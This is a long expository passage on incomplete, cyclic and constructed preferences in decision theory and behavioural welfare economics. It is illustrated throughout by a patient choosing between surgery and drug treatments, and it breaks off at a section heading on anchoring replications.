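The patient can use the improved operation to show someone who believes in complete preferences that "I can't rank them" doesn't mean "they're equal". If Surgery and Drug were equal, any improvement to Surgery would make it better than Drug. Raising Surgery's independence score to 4.2 raises its utility from 5.60 to 5.72 at w = 0.4, and from 6.40 to 6.48 at w = 0.6, so the improved version beats plain Surgery at every weight in the range. But Drug has a utility of 6.20 at w = 0.4 and 5.80 at w = 0.6, so neither version of Surgery is ranked against it.

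If plain Surgery and Drug had been tied, the patient would have to prefer improved Surgery to Drug, just as an extra fifty pounds would have settled a tie between the two jobs. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. It also works in reverse, with a slightly worse operation.

In this example, Surgery becomes better than Drug at every weight only when its independence score rises above 5, and worse at every weight only when the score falls below 2.5, so the two cannot be ranked over a wide range of scores. But any change in the score would break a tie at w = 0.5.

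The argument has two weak points. The first is that people cannot detect very small differences. A person with a complete ranking might not notice that a small improvement had broken a tie, just as nobody can taste one more grain of sugar in a cup of coffee. The economist Duncan Luce modelled this in 1956 by assuming that a person prefers one option to another only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. But if the same threshold applied to every comparison, a patient who missed the improvement when comparing Surgery with Drug should also miss it when comparing the two operations, whereas in fact the patient sees at once that the improved operation is better. A defender of the threshold would have to make it larger for treatments that differ in kind, which comes close to admitting that such treatments are harder to rank.

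The other weakness is more serious, because the test rules out a tie that the patient is aware of but not a ranking that the patient hasn't discovered. If the patient's true weight is 0.53, plain Surgery is better than Drug and improved Surgery is better still, but a patient who doesn't know that weight will say "I can't tell" both times.

The test also depends on people's judgements, which a single choice cannot replace. Bewley observes that anyone who has chosen x over y either will or will not accept a small bribe to switch, so an observer who equates preference with choice will find that incomparability is "an empty category". Bewley himself does not equate the two, and holds that a preference ordering explains only some of what a person does.

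### Ties and gaps in choices from larger menus

An observer cannot detect indecision from a single choice between two options, but may be able to detect it by comparing choices from several menus, as Eliaz and Ok show in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (2006).

The observer needs to know every option the person would be willing to take from each menu. The person might list them, or the observer might watch many choices and note which options the person ever picks, as in the version that Ok and Tserenjigmid adapt to random choice. Eliaz and Ok assume that people are willing to take any option that they do not rank below another on the menu. A patient offered Surgery and Drug would take either. If improved Surgery were added, the patient would take improved Surgery or Drug, but no longer plain Surgery.

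This pattern reveals a gap between Drug and plain Surgery. The patient accepted plain Surgery from the smaller menu, where Drug was also available, but rejected it and accepted Drug from the larger one. If the two had been tied, the patient would have rejected both once improved Surgery was available. A person is indifferent between two options only if they accept both or reject both whenever both are available. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices instead of judgements.

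The patient's behaviour violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard axiom of choice theory. Under this axiom, a person who has ever accepted x when y was available must also accept x from any other menu that contains x and from which they accept y. Eliaz and Ok weaken this requirement so that the person must accept x from a menu only if, for *every* option they accept from that menu, they have at some time accepted x when that option was available. The patient meets the weaker requirement because they have never accepted plain Surgery when improved Surgery was available.

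Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, finds a flaw in this method. If someone has both ties and gaps, replacing every tie with a gap leaves their choices exactly the same. Choices can therefore show that a pair is not tied, but to conclude that a pair is tied, the observer has to assume that people are indifferent between options they always treat alike. Even with that assumption, the method needs enough options. If two hospitals offer the identical operation and the patient can rank neither against Drug, the patient treats all three alike, and the observer cannot tell which pair is tied. Gerasimou finds that, among the possible preferences containing both ties and gaps, the method can distinguish the two in none of those with three options and in 54 of the 85 with four.

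Gerasimou prefers a test that lets people decline to choose. If people choose only when some option is at least as good as all the others, they never choose x or y when both are available and there is a gap between them, but they accept both or reject both when the two are tied. Replacing a tie with a gap therefore changes what they do. Experiments that use this idea raise their own questions, but in one with gift cards, the model behind Eliaz and Ok's test gave the best fit for only 19 of 273 participants, and only 6 of those had preferences in which it could distinguish ties from gaps.

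### What might lie behind a gap

None of these formulas explains why the patient cannot narrow w any further than 0.4 to 0.6. The reason matters to a doctor deciding whether to send the patient home to think again.

The simplest explanation is that the patient's preference is complete but the patient doesn't fully know it. They have a weight, or would have one if they understood what living with help involves, but haven't yet worked out what it is. More thought, a visit to a nursing home or a talk with a friend who knows them well could help them find it. This explanation is hard to refute, because its defender can always say that the patient hasn't thought for long enough. It becomes less convincing if the patient learns more and the range doesn't narrow.

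The philosopher John Broome argued in 1997 that such cases arise because "better" is vague. Like "bald" or "tall", it has borderline cases. As Surgery's independence score rises from 0 to 10, Surgery goes from clearly worse than Drug to clearly better, but somewhere in between there is a zone where it is neither true nor false that Surgery is better. On this view, more thought cannot find an answer in that zone because there is none, but the patient could still decide on a sharper standard, much as a legislature sets an exact age for adulthood.

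Vagueness differs from incomparability. If the options are incomparable, the claims that Surgery is better, that Drug is better and that the two are equal are all false. If "better" is vague, none of the three is definitely true, but on a common account of vagueness it is still true that one of them holds, because each way of making "better" precise makes one of them true. The set of utility functions fits both readings. Each w can represent one way of making "better" precise, or the whole set can describe someone who has no ranking.

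Broome also argued that the two cannot coexist. Suppose there were a zone of true incomparability with blurred edges. Near its upper edge, it is false that Drug is better than Surgery, but not definitely false that Surgery is better than Drug. Broome held that in such a case Surgery simply is better, which contradicts the supposition that the case is borderline. The zone would then need perfectly sharp edges, which seems hard to believe for judgements about health. The argument depends entirely on Broome's principle that Surgery is better in such cases, which critics such as the philosopher Erik Carlson have rejected. It is reasonable to doubt that a claim is true merely because the opposite claim is further from the truth.

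Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The sign of this is that one option can improve without becoming better than the other. Raz thought this happens because some values have no common measure, not because we know too little. Refusing to measure such values may even be part of valuing them properly, as when a person will not put a price on a friendship. On this view, more thought will not rank the options. It may help the patient see good reasons for each treatment, but those reasons do not settle the choice, and the patient must then simply choose. If Raz is right, the weight w is also a slightly misleading description, because giving w any value assumes the common measure that he thinks is missing.

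The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that the small-improvement argument shows that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang proposed a fourth relation, parity, which holds between comparable options when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang starts with an operation so bad that Drug is plainly better, then improves it a little at a time in one respect. Chang claims that such a small improvement cannot turn two comparable options into incomparable ones. Since the first operation was comparable with Drug, every later one is too, including those that are neither better than Drug, worse than it, nor equal to it.

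To many readers this argument looks like the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet the heap eventually disappears. If "comparable" is vague, each step may look safe and the conclusion may still be wrong. Chang replied that hard choices do not feel like borderline cases. People are content to settle whether a man is bald by stipulation, or even by a coin toss, but they would feel they had left something out if they chose between two careers that way. That difference is real, although the higher stakes may explain it as well as parity does. More thought may help the patient see that the treatments are on a par, but it will not give them a preference. Chang later suggested that a person can gain a new reason to choose one option by committing to it.

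The patient's answers about Surgery, improved Surgery and Drug fit all these accounts. Only the way the answers change after further thought can help distinguish the accounts, and it mainly helps show whether ignorance is the explanation. A doctor has good reason to let the patient think and learn more at first, but less reason to keep asking once the range has stopped narrowing.

### What people do when they must choose

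An incomplete preference rules some options out and leaves the others open. The patient should not choose plain Surgery if improved Surgery is available, but the preference doesn't determine whether to choose improved Surgery or Drug. Bewley accepts that someone's preferences are then not enough to predict what they will do, and suspects that this indeterminacy is real rather than a defect of the theory.

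It is also not obvious which options are acceptable to choose. Among the original three treatments, the patient ranks neither Surgery nor Drug above Combined. But a fair coin toss between Surgery and Drug has an expected utility of 5.90 at w = 0.4 and 6.10 at w = 0.6, while Combined has 5.84 and 6.06, so the patient prefers the coin toss to Combined at every weight in the range. Evren allows for preferences of this form and proposes a stricter notion of acceptable choice, which excludes an option like Combined even if no coin is available. The axioms do not determine whether a decision rule should use this notion or a more lenient one.

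Bewley's answer is to assume that a person gives up the status quo only for something they prefer to it. He calls this the inertia assumption. A patient already taking Drug will decline both Surgery and the improved version of it. A patient who has booked Surgery will decline Drug but accept the improved operation. These two patients may have the same preferences but end up with different treatments because they started with different ones. Since each switch has to be an improvement at every weight, no sequence of unexpected offers can bring a patient back to their original treatment worse off than before.

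The rule would also explain why people seldom bet on their disagreements, though they disagree all the time, which Bewley finds puzzling. Someone who puts the chance of rain between 30 and 50 per cent will pay up to 30p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and will sell such a ticket only for more than 50p. If a neighbour's range is 40 to 60 per cent, there is no price at which both want to trade. They will bet only if one person's range lies entirely above the other's. Karni and Vierø find a similar effect in a simple model of investment, where investors with more incomplete preferences are slower to respond to price changes and harder to predict.

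Bewley treats inertia as an extra assumption, not a requirement of rationality, and argues that the two are consistent. He admits that inertia can harm someone who fails to plan ahead. In his example, a person borrows against an uncertain future income without considering that insurance might later come on the market. When it does, they decline it because buying it is not an improvement under every probability they entertain. Had they allowed for the possibility at the start, they could have borrowed slightly more and planned to buy some insurance. This plan would have been better under every one of those probabilities, however small the chance that insurance would be offered. Bewley defends inertia by arguing that nobody can plan for everything and that sticking to a plan saves a person from endless reconsideration.

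The rule is also of little use to someone who has just received a diagnosis. If the status quo is no treatment, and all three treatments are better than that, the rule permits any of them. If the hospital has provisionally booked an operation and the patient regards the booking as the status quo, following the rule means keeping it, so whoever made the booking has in effect chosen the treatment.

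## Several conflicting rankings in one person

A patient may be unable to settle on a treatment because they have two conflicting rankings, rather than no ranking at all. If a doctor asks them to rank the treatments by how long they would live, the patient immediately answers Surgery, then Combined, then Drug. If the doctor asks for a ranking by how well each treatment protects their independence, the patient gives the reverse order just as quickly. Each ranking is complete and transitive. On this view, inconsistency arises only when the patient must use both rankings to pick one treatment.

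### A cycle from one steady rule

Suppose the patient compares longevity first, ignores any gap under 2 points, and then goes by independence.

| Pair | Longevity gap | Deciding scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined and Surgery | 1.5 | Independence, 5.4 against 4 | Combined |
| Drug and Combined | 1.5 | Independence, 7 against 5.4 | Drug |
| Surgery and Drug | 3 | Longevity, 8 against 5 | Surgery |

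The three choices form a cycle, although the patient applies the same rule each time without error. The patient gives up some longevity twice because each loss seems too small to matter, but the two losses together are large enough to matter.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied rules of this kind in 1969. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) gives the general form. The person has an ordered list of criteria f₁, f₂, … and a threshold σ. They go down the list to the first criterion on which options x and y differ by more than σ, and prefer the one that scores higher on it. Rescaling the scores gives each criterion its own threshold, so the patient can ignore gaps under 2 in longevity but count almost any gap in independence.

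Tversky thought such rules too restrictive for many settings, because no gain on a later criterion can make up for a large loss on an earlier one. Manzini and Mariotti consider this too pessimistic. They prove that for any finite collection of menus, these rules can reproduce any choices produced by applying a fixed sequence of criteria, provided no single criterion contains a cycle. This holds even if each criterion only sorts options into good, neutral and bad.

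A rule for comparing pairs does not determine which treatment the patient takes when all three are available. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) propose a shortlist. The patient removes every option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then uses the second criterion to choose from the rest. Surgery beats Drug on longevity, so the patient removes Drug. Combined then beats Surgery on independence, so the patient takes Combined. A patient who put independence first, with the same threshold of 2, would also take Combined, because Drug would beat Surgery on independence and then lose to Combined on longevity. Yet Combined does not have the highest utility of the three at any value of the weight w.

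Au and Kawai (2011) show in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice with Transitive Rationales* that cycles can arise even if the first criterion is transitive and the second is a standard preference, as is the case for this patient.

The shortlist method is testable. Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices fit it if and only if they meet two conditions. First, an option that the person picks from each of two menus must also be their pick from the combined menu. Second, if they pick x when only x and y are available, and pick x again from a larger menu containing y, they must not pick y from any subset of that menu that includes both. The method cannot explain a person who rejects an option that wins every pairwise comparison, because such an option would survive every round of elimination, however many criteria the person used.

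A polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake behaves this way. The guest takes the smaller of any two slices, and so chooses the smallest of three slices over each of the others in a pair. But when offered all three at once, the guest takes the middle one.

Cycles are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite one study in which 52 per cent of the choice patterns over four options contained a cycle, and another in which 64 per cent of participants produced at least one cycle among three options. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because somebody who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time with three options and 62.5 per cent of the time with four. Cycles that mostly ran in the direction predicted by a rule like the patient's would be better evidence for it, since coin tosses produce both directions equally often.

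### As many rankings as it takes

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) let the person use a different ranking for each menu. A set of rankings explains the person's choices if every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. Their first example is a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings explain these choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The explanation is plausible because frog's legs may indicate a good kitchen.

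The difficulty is that any pattern of choices fits some set of rankings. Kalai and colleagues prove that with N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough. If b is an option the person does not pick from the full menu, each of the other N − 1 options can be given a ranking that puts it first and b second. When the person picks one of those options, its own ranking explains the choice. When they pick b, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the missing option's ranking puts b above everything available.

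With three treatments, a patient can choose from the three pairs and the full menu in 24 possible ways. A single ranking can explain 6 of these patterns, and the shortlist method can explain 12. Two freely chosen rankings can explain all 24, so finding two that fit is no evidence that the patient has two rankings.

The two rankings inferred from a person's choices may also be the wrong ones. The patient who puts longevity first uses only the longevity and independence rankings, but neither puts Combined first, so in this framework they cannot explain why the patient chooses Combined from the full menu. Two other rankings, Combined > Drug > Surgery and Surgery > Drug > Combined, fit all four choices but correspond to nothing the patient cares about.

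Kalai and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed judging an explanation by how few rankings it needs. With N options, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero as N grows, so a small number would be informative. But a habit with a simple explanation can also need many rankings. The guest who takes the second-largest slice needs 6 rankings for 64 slices, and a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale needs more than 40 for 100 candidates, though the voter may just be balancing the same two opposite rankings every time. Kalai and colleagues accept that their approach is crude, and that an observer who knows a person's motives should use that knowledge.

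### Choosing before the conflict is settled

The philosopher Isaac Levi, in *Hard Choices* (1986), denies that a person's values always form a single ranking. People often have to choose before they have balanced one value against another, and he argues that a rational choice then only needs to be "admissible", not the best. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives his rule that an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pairing of a probability function with a utility function that the person has not ruled out.

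For a patient whose w lies between 0.4 and 0.6, Surgery and Drug are both admissible. Combined is admissible against either of them alone, but not when all three are available, so Levi's rule doesn't reduce to a single preference relation over pairs of options.

Under this rule, each of the longevity-first patient's pairwise choices is admissible, even though together they form a cycle. Choosing Combined from the full menu is not admissible, because it would not be the best option under any way of settling the conflict between longevity and independence within the patient's range. A defender of the shortlist method can reply that this patient never agreed to weigh the two values at a constant rate. The dispute is about whether a person in conflict should choose an option that would be best under some resolution of the conflict, or may choose a compromise that avoids a large loss on either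 value.

Levi's rule does not predict whether the patient will take Surgery or Drug. Levi lets further considerations, such as how bad the worst case would be, decide among admissible options. The lowest utility in the patient's range is 5.80 for Drug and 5.60 for Surgery, so a cautious patient might take Drug. Helzner (2013), in *Rationalizing two-tiered choice functions through conditional choice*, notes that such two-stage rules are hard to characterise by the usual conditions on choices, which makes them harder to test than the shortlist method.

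### Keeping only what the rankings agree on

A doctor who accepts that a patient has several rankings might act only where all the rankings agree. Jerry Green and Daniel Hojman proposed this in 2007 as a way to judge what is good for a person with conflicting preferences. The result is usually an incomplete preference, with the same structure as a multi-utility representation. The patient's longevity and independence rankings don't agree on how to order any two of the three treatments. They agree only that the improved operation, which has an independence score of 4.2, is at least as good as the old one.

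Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reach a similar rule without assuming anything about what goes on inside the person. They describe each choice by the menu and by its framing, meaning any circumstance that may affect the choice but should not matter to somebody choosing on the person's behalf. Examples are the order of the options, the default, or the time at which the person decides. Their relation P* is then

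x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any menu or framing that counts.

Suppose a hospital has two leaflets about the treatments. One shows a patient with their grandchildren and moves w to 0.55. The other shows a nursing home and moves w to 0.45.

| Treatment | Utility after the grandchildren leaflet | Utility after the nursing-home leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Improved Surgery | 6.290 | 5.910 |
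| Surgery | 6.200 | 5.800 |
| Combined | 6.005 | 5.895 |
| Drug | 5.900 | 6.100 |

The patient never takes Surgery or Combined when improved Surgery is available, whichever leaflet they read. P* therefore ranks improved Surgery above both and leaves every other pair unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if the person maximises some utility function under each framing, and every menu can appear under every framing, then P* ranks one option above another exactly when all of those utility functions do.

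The two approaches give different results for the longevity-first patient, whose choices don't depend on framing. This patient never takes Surgery when Combined is available and never takes Drug when Surgery is available, so P* ranks Combined above Surgery and Surgery above Drug. It doesn't rank Combined against Drug, because the patient takes Drug from the pair and Combined from the full menu. P* is therefore not transitive, but Combined is still the only one of the three treatments with no other ranked above it. Unanimity between the longevity and independence rankings would have ruled out none of the three.

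P* cannot contain a cycle if the person would choose something from every finite menu, including menus nobody has yet offered them. Suppose it did contain a cycle, and the person faced a menu of exactly the options in it. Each option would have another ranked above it on the menu, so the person could not choose any of them.

### Too few rankings, or the wrong ones

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, object that unanimity typically ranks few options, and fewer as the data grow. For example, if a third leaflet moved the patient's w to 0.44, Combined would come slightly ahead of improved Surgery. P* would then lose one of its two rankings, so the doctor would have less guidance despite having more evidence about the patient.

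Bernheim and Rangel accept that P* can leave much unranked when choices conflict severely. But they prove that any relation that ranks more options will sometimes place an available option above the one the person chose, and that P* approaches an ordinary complete preference as the inconsistencies shrink. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, examined standard laboratory and field data sets and found that two approaches of this kind usually leave little doubt about what to select from each menu. This result was not guaranteed, since an earlier version of the paper reports that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand. The finding is reassuring for familiar purchases, where people are nearly consistent, but less so for a patient whose answer depends on a leaflet.

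Rubinstein and Salant also argue that unanimous rankings can be wrong about what a person prefers. Suppose someone ranks four options (c, b, a, d) on one occasion and (d, b, a, c) on another, so that b comes above a both times. Suppose also that anyone who mistakenly reverses two options also reverses everything that lies between them in their true ranking. Only two true rankings, (c, a, b, d) and (d, a, b, c), could then have produced both answers, and both put a above b. If the first is the true one, the person swapped two neighbours on one occasion and reversed the whole ranking on the other.

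This shows that a person's answers can all agree and still be wrong if the same mistake affects all of them. But the conclusion depends on a specific theory of error and on the person having a true ranking, which Bernheim and Rangel do not assume. A doctor would need good evidence for both the theory and the true ranking to overrule a patient's unanimous answers.

The hardest problem is deciding which framings count, because whoever excludes a leaflet also chooses the treatment. If the hospital disregards one of the two leaflets, P* ranks all four treatments, with improved Surgery on top if it disregards the nursing-home leaflet and Drug on top if it disregards the other.

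Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left and steps into traffic coming from the right, which doesn't mean that the visitor wanted to be hit. Similarly, a hospital could discard a choice that a patient made after misreading the survival figures. But both leaflets may be accurate, and the patient may have understood them.

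Asking the patient which leaflet should count raises the same problem, because that question also has to be framed somehow. Bernheim and Rangel point out that each such higher-level choice is another choice that can conflict with the others, and that the choices themselves cannot justify the judgement that it deserves special authority. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, compares two other policies. The first is to defer only to choices that stay the same across contexts and times, which here means offering no view between Drug and improved Surgery. The second is to defer only to choices that people make after reasoning about them, which requires evidence about how the patient arrived at each answer.

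### Repairing a ranking by the smallest change

Someone who has to act for the patient may prefer a complete ranking to a list of open questions, and look for the ranking that changes as little as possible of what the patient said. In *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, the pseudonymous writer niplav draws each judgement as an arrow from the preferred option to the other, then searches for the strict ranking that requires adding and removing the fewest arrows. In later work, niplav proves that this is the same as removing the fewest arrows needed to break every cycle and then filling in the missing comparisons.

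Removing any one of the patient's three judgements breaks the cycle. Dropping "Combined over Surgery" puts Surgery first, dropping "Drug over Combined" puts Combined first, and dropping "Surgery over Drug" puts Drug first. The three repairs are equally small, so the method doesn't help the patient choose between the treatments.

More judgements can break the tie. If someone compares four options and five of their six judgements fit the order a, b, c, d, while the sixth puts d above a, then reversing the sixth is the single smallest repair. But niplav found that across all possible sets of arrows among four options, fewer than 6 per cent had only one smallest repair, and the average number of equally small repairs was about nine. Most of those sets are far more haphazard than a real person's judgements, so the problem is probably smaller in practice. Trying every ranking also becomes impractical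 as options are added, since ten options have 3.6 million possible rankings and twenty have more than two quintillion.

The method treats all judgements as equally dispensable. It also always produces a complete ranking without ties, so it orders even pairs that the person could not compare. niplav asks, but does not answer, whether adding a judgement changes a person's preferences more than removing one.

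Rubinstein and Salant describe another repair, proposed by Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester, who measure how far a person's choices are from maximising each possible ranking and take the closest ranking as the guide to the person's welfare. If the measure is the number of choices that conflict with a ranking, the patient's choice from the full menu breaks the tie. The ranking Combined, Surgery, Drug conflicts with one of the four choices, and every other ranking conflicts with at least two.

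A third approach uses the strength of each judgement. niplav applies Hodge decomposition, which gives each option a score so that the differences between scores match the stated strengths as closely as possible. The scores cannot match the cyclic part of the preference. Suppose the strength of each of the patient's judgements is the gap in the scores that decided it: 1.4 for Combined over Surgery, 1.6 for Drug over Combined, and 3 for Surgery over Drug. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.53 for Surgery, −0.07 for Combined and −0.47 for Drug. This ranking keeps the patient's strongest judgement and reverses the other two. The cyclic part has a strength of 2 on every pair, twice the largest difference between the fitted scores, so the fitted ranking accounts for little of what the patient said.

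The calculation also gives a point of longevity and a point of independence equal weight. If a point of independence counts for more than two points of longevity, Drug comes first instead. The patient's rule didn't set their relative importance, so the repair requires adding that judgement.

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed getting more of these judgements from the person. He wanted to give an AI system a utility function for a particular person that it could act on. He starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes between a few imagined situations while leaving most of the world in the background. "I would hate to need help with washing" might express one, and "I want to see my granddaughter married" another. The procedure weights each preference by how strongly the person holds it, then combines them into one utility function. The person's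 preferences about their own preferences can change the weights. If a patient wishes that photographs of nursing homes didn't frighten them so much, that is a reason to discount the answers they gave after seeing one.

This improves on counting arrows because it gives the patient some say in which judgements should be overridden. But preferences about preferences can also conflict, and Armstrong's procedure needs default rules for those cases. An observer cannot avoid such assumptions by watching more closely because, as niplav notes, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any action is equally compatible with a preference for it and with a systematic bias towards it. Armstrong therefore aimed for an adequate utility function and did not claim that a person's partial preferences determine a unique one.

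## Preferences formed in the act of answering

Many psychologists think a patient has some general values, such as a dread of dependence and a wish to see the grandchildren grow up, but works out a preference between Surgery and Drug only when somebody asks for one. This is called a constructed preference, and a different question might have produced a different one. These psychologists therefore doubt an assumption shared by three other explanations of a patient's wavering answers, which are that the answers might come from one hidden weight, a range of weights or several conflicting rankings. All three assume that the weights or rankings existed before the doctor asked.

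The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff developed the view that people often form preferences when asked for them, starting in about 1970. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic introduces it with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". An economist who treats answers as noisy readings of a fixed preference is like the first umpire. Slovic sides with the third, but only for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgical treatments. Fischhoff made a similar distinction in 1991. People may have ready answers to questions they have often faced, but they have to derive other answers from a few basic values, and they can do so in more than one way.

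### Two bets of equal value

The main evidence comes from gambling experiments. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Students chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many showed preference reversals, putting the higher price on the bet they had rejected.

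| Experiment | Students | Price requested | Money at stake | Chose the safer bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Neither indifference nor haste explains these reversals well. In the first experiment, students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high when they later priced the other bet higher. In the third experiment, each student made every choice and set every price three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic also recorded an interview with a student who had chosen a 35 in 36 chance of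 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600 points all three times. He had priced the bet he chose at 400 points each time, and the bet he rejected at 500, 650 and 550. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but 88 per cent put a higher price on the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer bet. A gambler's choice therefore barely predicted which bet they would price higher.

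Economists saw this as a threat. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding and listed thirteen possible flaws in the earlier experiments, including that the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted even when they offered better incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions.

### Why choosing and pricing disagree

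A person who chooses one bet but puts a higher price on the other might have cyclical preferences, or might have named a price that doesn't match what they would accept. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to distinguish these explanations. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3 and the long shot at $5. The experimenter then offers them $4 in place of either bet. If both prices are accurate, they will take the long shot over the $4 and the $4 over the safer bet, so their preferences are cyclical. If they take the $4 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. Only 10 per cent of the reversals came from cycles, and overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds.

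Slovic's explanation is that a question draws attention to whatever is measured in the same units as the answer. Someone asked to price a bet starts from the prize, also a sum of money, and lowers it too little to account for the risk. In the second of the 1971 experiments, people put a higher price on the long shot when its prize was larger relative to the safer bet's, but they were no more likely to choose it. When Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the money with non-cash prizes such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Since some reversals remained, matching units cannot be the whole explanation.

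People's choices and valuations can also conflict when no risk is involved. In one experiment, 74 per cent of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, but 75 per cent put a higher present value on the $2,500.

A related effect arises when people adjust one option until it is as good as another. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one saving more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Slovic suggests that people choosing between options look for a reason they can defend, such as "it saves more lives", whereas people filling in a number have to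 think about how much money to trade for each life.

The same could happen to the patient choosing a treatment. If asked to choose, they might take Surgery, because living longer is easy to defend. If asked what longevity score would make Drug exactly as good as Surgery, they might say 4.5. Drug scores 5, so this answer implies they prefer Drug. Their choice implies a weight on longevity, w, above 0.5, while their matching answer implies a weight of about 0.46, and neither question is obviously the right one to ask.

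Random error around a stable preference can produce some reversals, as O'Donoghue and colleagues showed. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had people choose between a safer bet and a long shot nine times, and also measured the range of prices over which they were unsure. But when they simulated the experiment a million times with a single random process for both choosing and pricing, the simulations did not reproduce the number of reversals or their lopsided direction. Separate processes for the two tasks reproduced both, so people's answers were partly random, but the randomness depended on whether they were choosing or pricing.

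If preferences depend on the question, whoever asks it is partly responsible for the answer. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that people who survey the public about the value of clean air or wetlands should work like architects, who help to build a defensible value, rather than archaeologists, who uncover one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean considered the problem in medicine, where doctors ask patients to make the decision partly out of respect for the patients' own preferences. He concluded that if a doctor's explanation helps to form those preferences, the doctor has to take part in forming them knowingly, without dominating the patient, though he offered no simple rule for doing this.

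### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student wrote down whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay for it. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 from those in the bottom fifth. Some of these answers led to real purchases. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, because later estimates stay close to an arbitrary earlier number.

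Yet the students were consistent about which products were better. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

The students may not have known how much they would enjoy the products, so Ariely and colleagues turned to an experience that people could sample beforehand. They played 132 people a 30-second high-pitched scream, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. On average, the 10-cent group wanted 40 cents and the 50-cent group wanted 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between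 them did not close over nine rounds.

In another experiment the sounds lasted up to ten minutes, and the order in which people priced them mattered a great deal.

| Order of pricing | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

People who began with the shortest sound wanted more payment for listening to 300 seconds of screaming than people who began with the longest sound wanted for 600 seconds. Each group had settled on an amount for its first sound and adjusted the later amounts to fit.

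Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. If an offer falls inside the range, their values don't determine whether they accept it, but they then treat their answer as a precedent. This is close to an incomplete preference that the first answer completes. Suppose a doctor asks the patient whether they would give up one point of independence for 0.9 points of longevity. A yes implies that w is at least 0.53, which favours Surgery. If the doctor instead asks whether they would give up one point of longevity for 0.9 points of independence, a yes implies that w is at most 0.47, which favours Drug. A patient whose range for w runs from 0.4 to 0.6 could say yes to whichever question came first and then answer every later question consistently, so their consistency would not be evidence that they had a preference before the doctor asked.

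### How anchoring has fared in replications

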